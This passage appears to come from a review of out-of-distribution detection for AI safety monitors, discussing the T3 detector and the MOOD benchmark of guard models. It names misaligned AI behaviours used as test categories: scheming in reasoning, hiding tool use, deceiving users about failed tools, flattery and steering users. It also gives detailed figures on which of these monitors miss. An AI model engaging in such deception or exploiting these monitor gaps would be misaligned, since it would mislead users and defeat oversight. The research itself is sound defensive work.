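| Hateful and offensive posts (Davidson) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
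| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Toxic prompts (OR-Bench) | 25.2% | 14.8% |
| Harmful questions (BeaverTails) | 87.6% | 72.7% |

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 makes up to 40 times fewer false rejections than specialized safety models. The advantage is often smaller against the best competitor. On the Davidson posts, for instance, Perspective API, a commercial service, makes about three times as many false rejections as T3. On adversarial prompts, T3 did better than most specialized models on some benchmarks, but often rejected many safe prompts in doing so.

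T3 also gave stable results across languages, although the paper describes its training text as English. On a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, the SVM version had an AUC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. On a second set covering nine languages, the Gaussian version scored between 0.947 and 0.960.

### Whether unusual text is unsafe

T3 assumes that unusual text is unsafe, and most of these benchmarks do not test that assumption. The safe texts are mainly instructions and questions for AI assistants, while many of the violations are social media posts. A harmless post would also look unusual next to the safe texts. The language tests have the same weakness. They compare harmful text in each language with the general safe corpus instead of harmless text in that language, so a rule that rejected all Japanese text would do well on the Japanese test.

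T3 does worse when safe and harmful texts come from the same source. OR-Bench includes safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and T3 rejected about a quarter of them even after training on 3,500 others like them. On HH-RLHF, where the task was to separate the responses people preferred from those they rejected, T3 and every other method performed at about chance. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the preferred responses contain a lot of toxic language and are nearly identical to the rejected ones. That is a fair objection to the data, but it also confirms that T3 needs violations to look different from acceptable text.

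Many violations look similar to the reference texts. The questions in BeaverTails are often in ordinary language, and the SVM version's AUC on them is only 0.61, while DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, scores 0.85. Harmless text can also look very different from the reference texts. When the reference texts are mathematics problems, nearly all the methods in the paper separate them almost perfectly from questions about cooking or literature. That could keep a mathematics tutor on topic, but differing from the reference texts does not make a question unsafe.

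T3's low false-rejection rates also depend on testing texts in batches. With precision and density alone, the rate was 21% to 35% on four benchmarks. Adding recall and coverage reduced it to between 0.1% and 1.6%. These two features work well when a batch contains many similar violations, because each violation's nearest neighbours are other violations, so the ball around it that reaches those neighbours is small and contains no reference texts.

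They do not help when a single violation arrives among harmless texts, because the violation's ball must then extend to the kth nearest harmless text. If the harmless texts come from the same distribution as the reference texts, then however strange the violation is, its ball contains on average a fraction k/n of the reference texts, the same as for a harmless text. T3 therefore gets much of its accuracy from the unlabelled batch, as AdaDetect does, and may perform much worse where violations are rare.

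### Guard models on unfamiliar violations

A guard model is a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of harm that it is difficult to find one missing from their training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that exclude seven kinds of misaligned behavior, then tested them on those seven kinds. The resulting benchmark is called MOOD.

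The researchers combined the guards with two forms of out-of-distribution detection. The first fits a Gaussian to the guard's activations on safe conversations and computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new conversation is from the centre relative to the spread in each direction. The second is perplexity, which is high when a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. The combined score is the guard's score plus λ times the detector's. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar violations.

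Each monitor's threshold rejects 1% of familiar safe conversations. Like a conformal threshold, it limits false rejection only for behavior similar to the calibration data. The next table gives the share of violations that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught.

| Violation | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
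| Steering users into harmful choices | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Scheming in visible reasoning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Deceiving users about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Detection also improved on the seventh unfamiliar kind, adversarial prompts. The paper reports that average detection rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors, but this average includes the familiar violations. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, detection rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the monitor still missed about three in five unfamiliar violations.

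The high score for steering users into harmful choices may be partly due to overlap with the training data. An automated check matched 7.8% of the guard's training conversations to the description of this behavior, more than for any other. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to mistakes by the model that ran the check.

They also report that adding detectors can make up for a large difference in model size. A guard based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with both detectors, caught 36.7% of violations on average, compared with 36.0% for a guard about 20 times larger without them. Without the familiar violations, the figures are 29.9% and 28.5%. Much of this advantage comes from scheming, where the small guard was already ahead without detectors (35.8% against 24.8%). The result did not hold for the Gemma family, where the 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged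 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard alone.

Adding the two scores can leave the accepted region unbounded. Suppose the guard's score is a linear function of the same activations as the Mahalanobis distance, and let σ be that score's standard deviation over safe training conversations. Moving one unit of distance in the direction the guard rates safest lowers its score by σ and raises the detector's term by λ. The region is therefore bounded only if λ is greater than σ. If σ = 2 and λ = 1, the combined score falls by 1 with each unit, and the monitor accepts behavior arbitrarily far from its training data. Thresholding the two scores separately, as suggested earlier for level sets and classifiers, would bound the region.

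MOOD tests whether monitors flag unusual but harmless text, using harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. The monitor flagged 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance and 10.9% with perplexity. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis distance reduced its false rejections to 7.6%, while average detection stayed at 44.8%.

This result is encouraging for developers who can review what a monitor flags. But the new examples probably make all Swahili look more familiar to the monitor, including harmful Swahili, which the researchers did not test. The correction also requires someone to notice the false rejections and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

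Training on more kinds of violation helped unevenly. The researchers added six of the seven unfamiliar kinds to the Gemma 2 9B guard's training data and tested it on the seventh. The guard caught 81.6% of scheming when scheming was left out, up from 37.1%, but only 1.9% of insecure code when that was left out.

### How much depends on the representation

A score averaged over a whole conversation, such as perplexity, can hide a short violation. If 490 tokens each have a surprise of 2 and the 10 tokens of a false statement each have a surprise of 8, the average rises only from 2 to 2.12. Feng and colleagues say perplexity misses deception about tools because of this kind of dilution.

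Training a guard can also remove useful distinctions. In the activations of their largest Qwen guard, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and user steering lay near the same line, so the Mahalanobis distance added little. Deception about tools and insecure code lay farther from it. The Mahalanobis distance improved their detection most in relative terms, but detection still stayed below 4%. The researchers suggest that a model's representation can lose distinctions that do not matter in its training data. If so, training on a narrow set of violations could hide other violations from a detector that uses the same activations.

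For some models, the Safety Polytope depends heavily on its encoder. On Ministral-8B, steering without the encoder gave essentially no protection against adversarial prompts, while steering with it stopped nearly all of them. On Qwen2-1.5B, the encoder made no significant difference. The accuracy of the follow-up's polytopes varied by about 8 percentage points between language models and about 3 between layers of the same model.

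Even with fixed vectors, results depend on how distance is measured. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and obtained an AUC of 0.733 with ordinary distance from the centre and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance. This gap is a practical example of the coordinate dependence that Le Lan and Dinh describe.

The two papers also disagree about which representation to use. Ganguly and colleagues prefer general-purpose encoders, citing evidence that fine-tuning a model for a task breaks up the clusters that make unfamiliar text easier to detect. Feng and colleagues got better results from a fine-tuned model. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the Gemma 2 9B guard raised detection of the seven unfamiliar kinds from 31.3% to 38.1% with the fine-tuned guard's activations at the last token, but only to 32.1% with the original model's activations at the same token.

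They compared six such options, and the other four did little better than the original model's last token. This comparison used the unfamiliar violations, which a developer would not have. On familiar violations, the best and worst options differed by only half a percentage point, or about four of the 784 test conversations. The guard's last token scored highest there too, but a difference that small would give a developer little reason to choose it.
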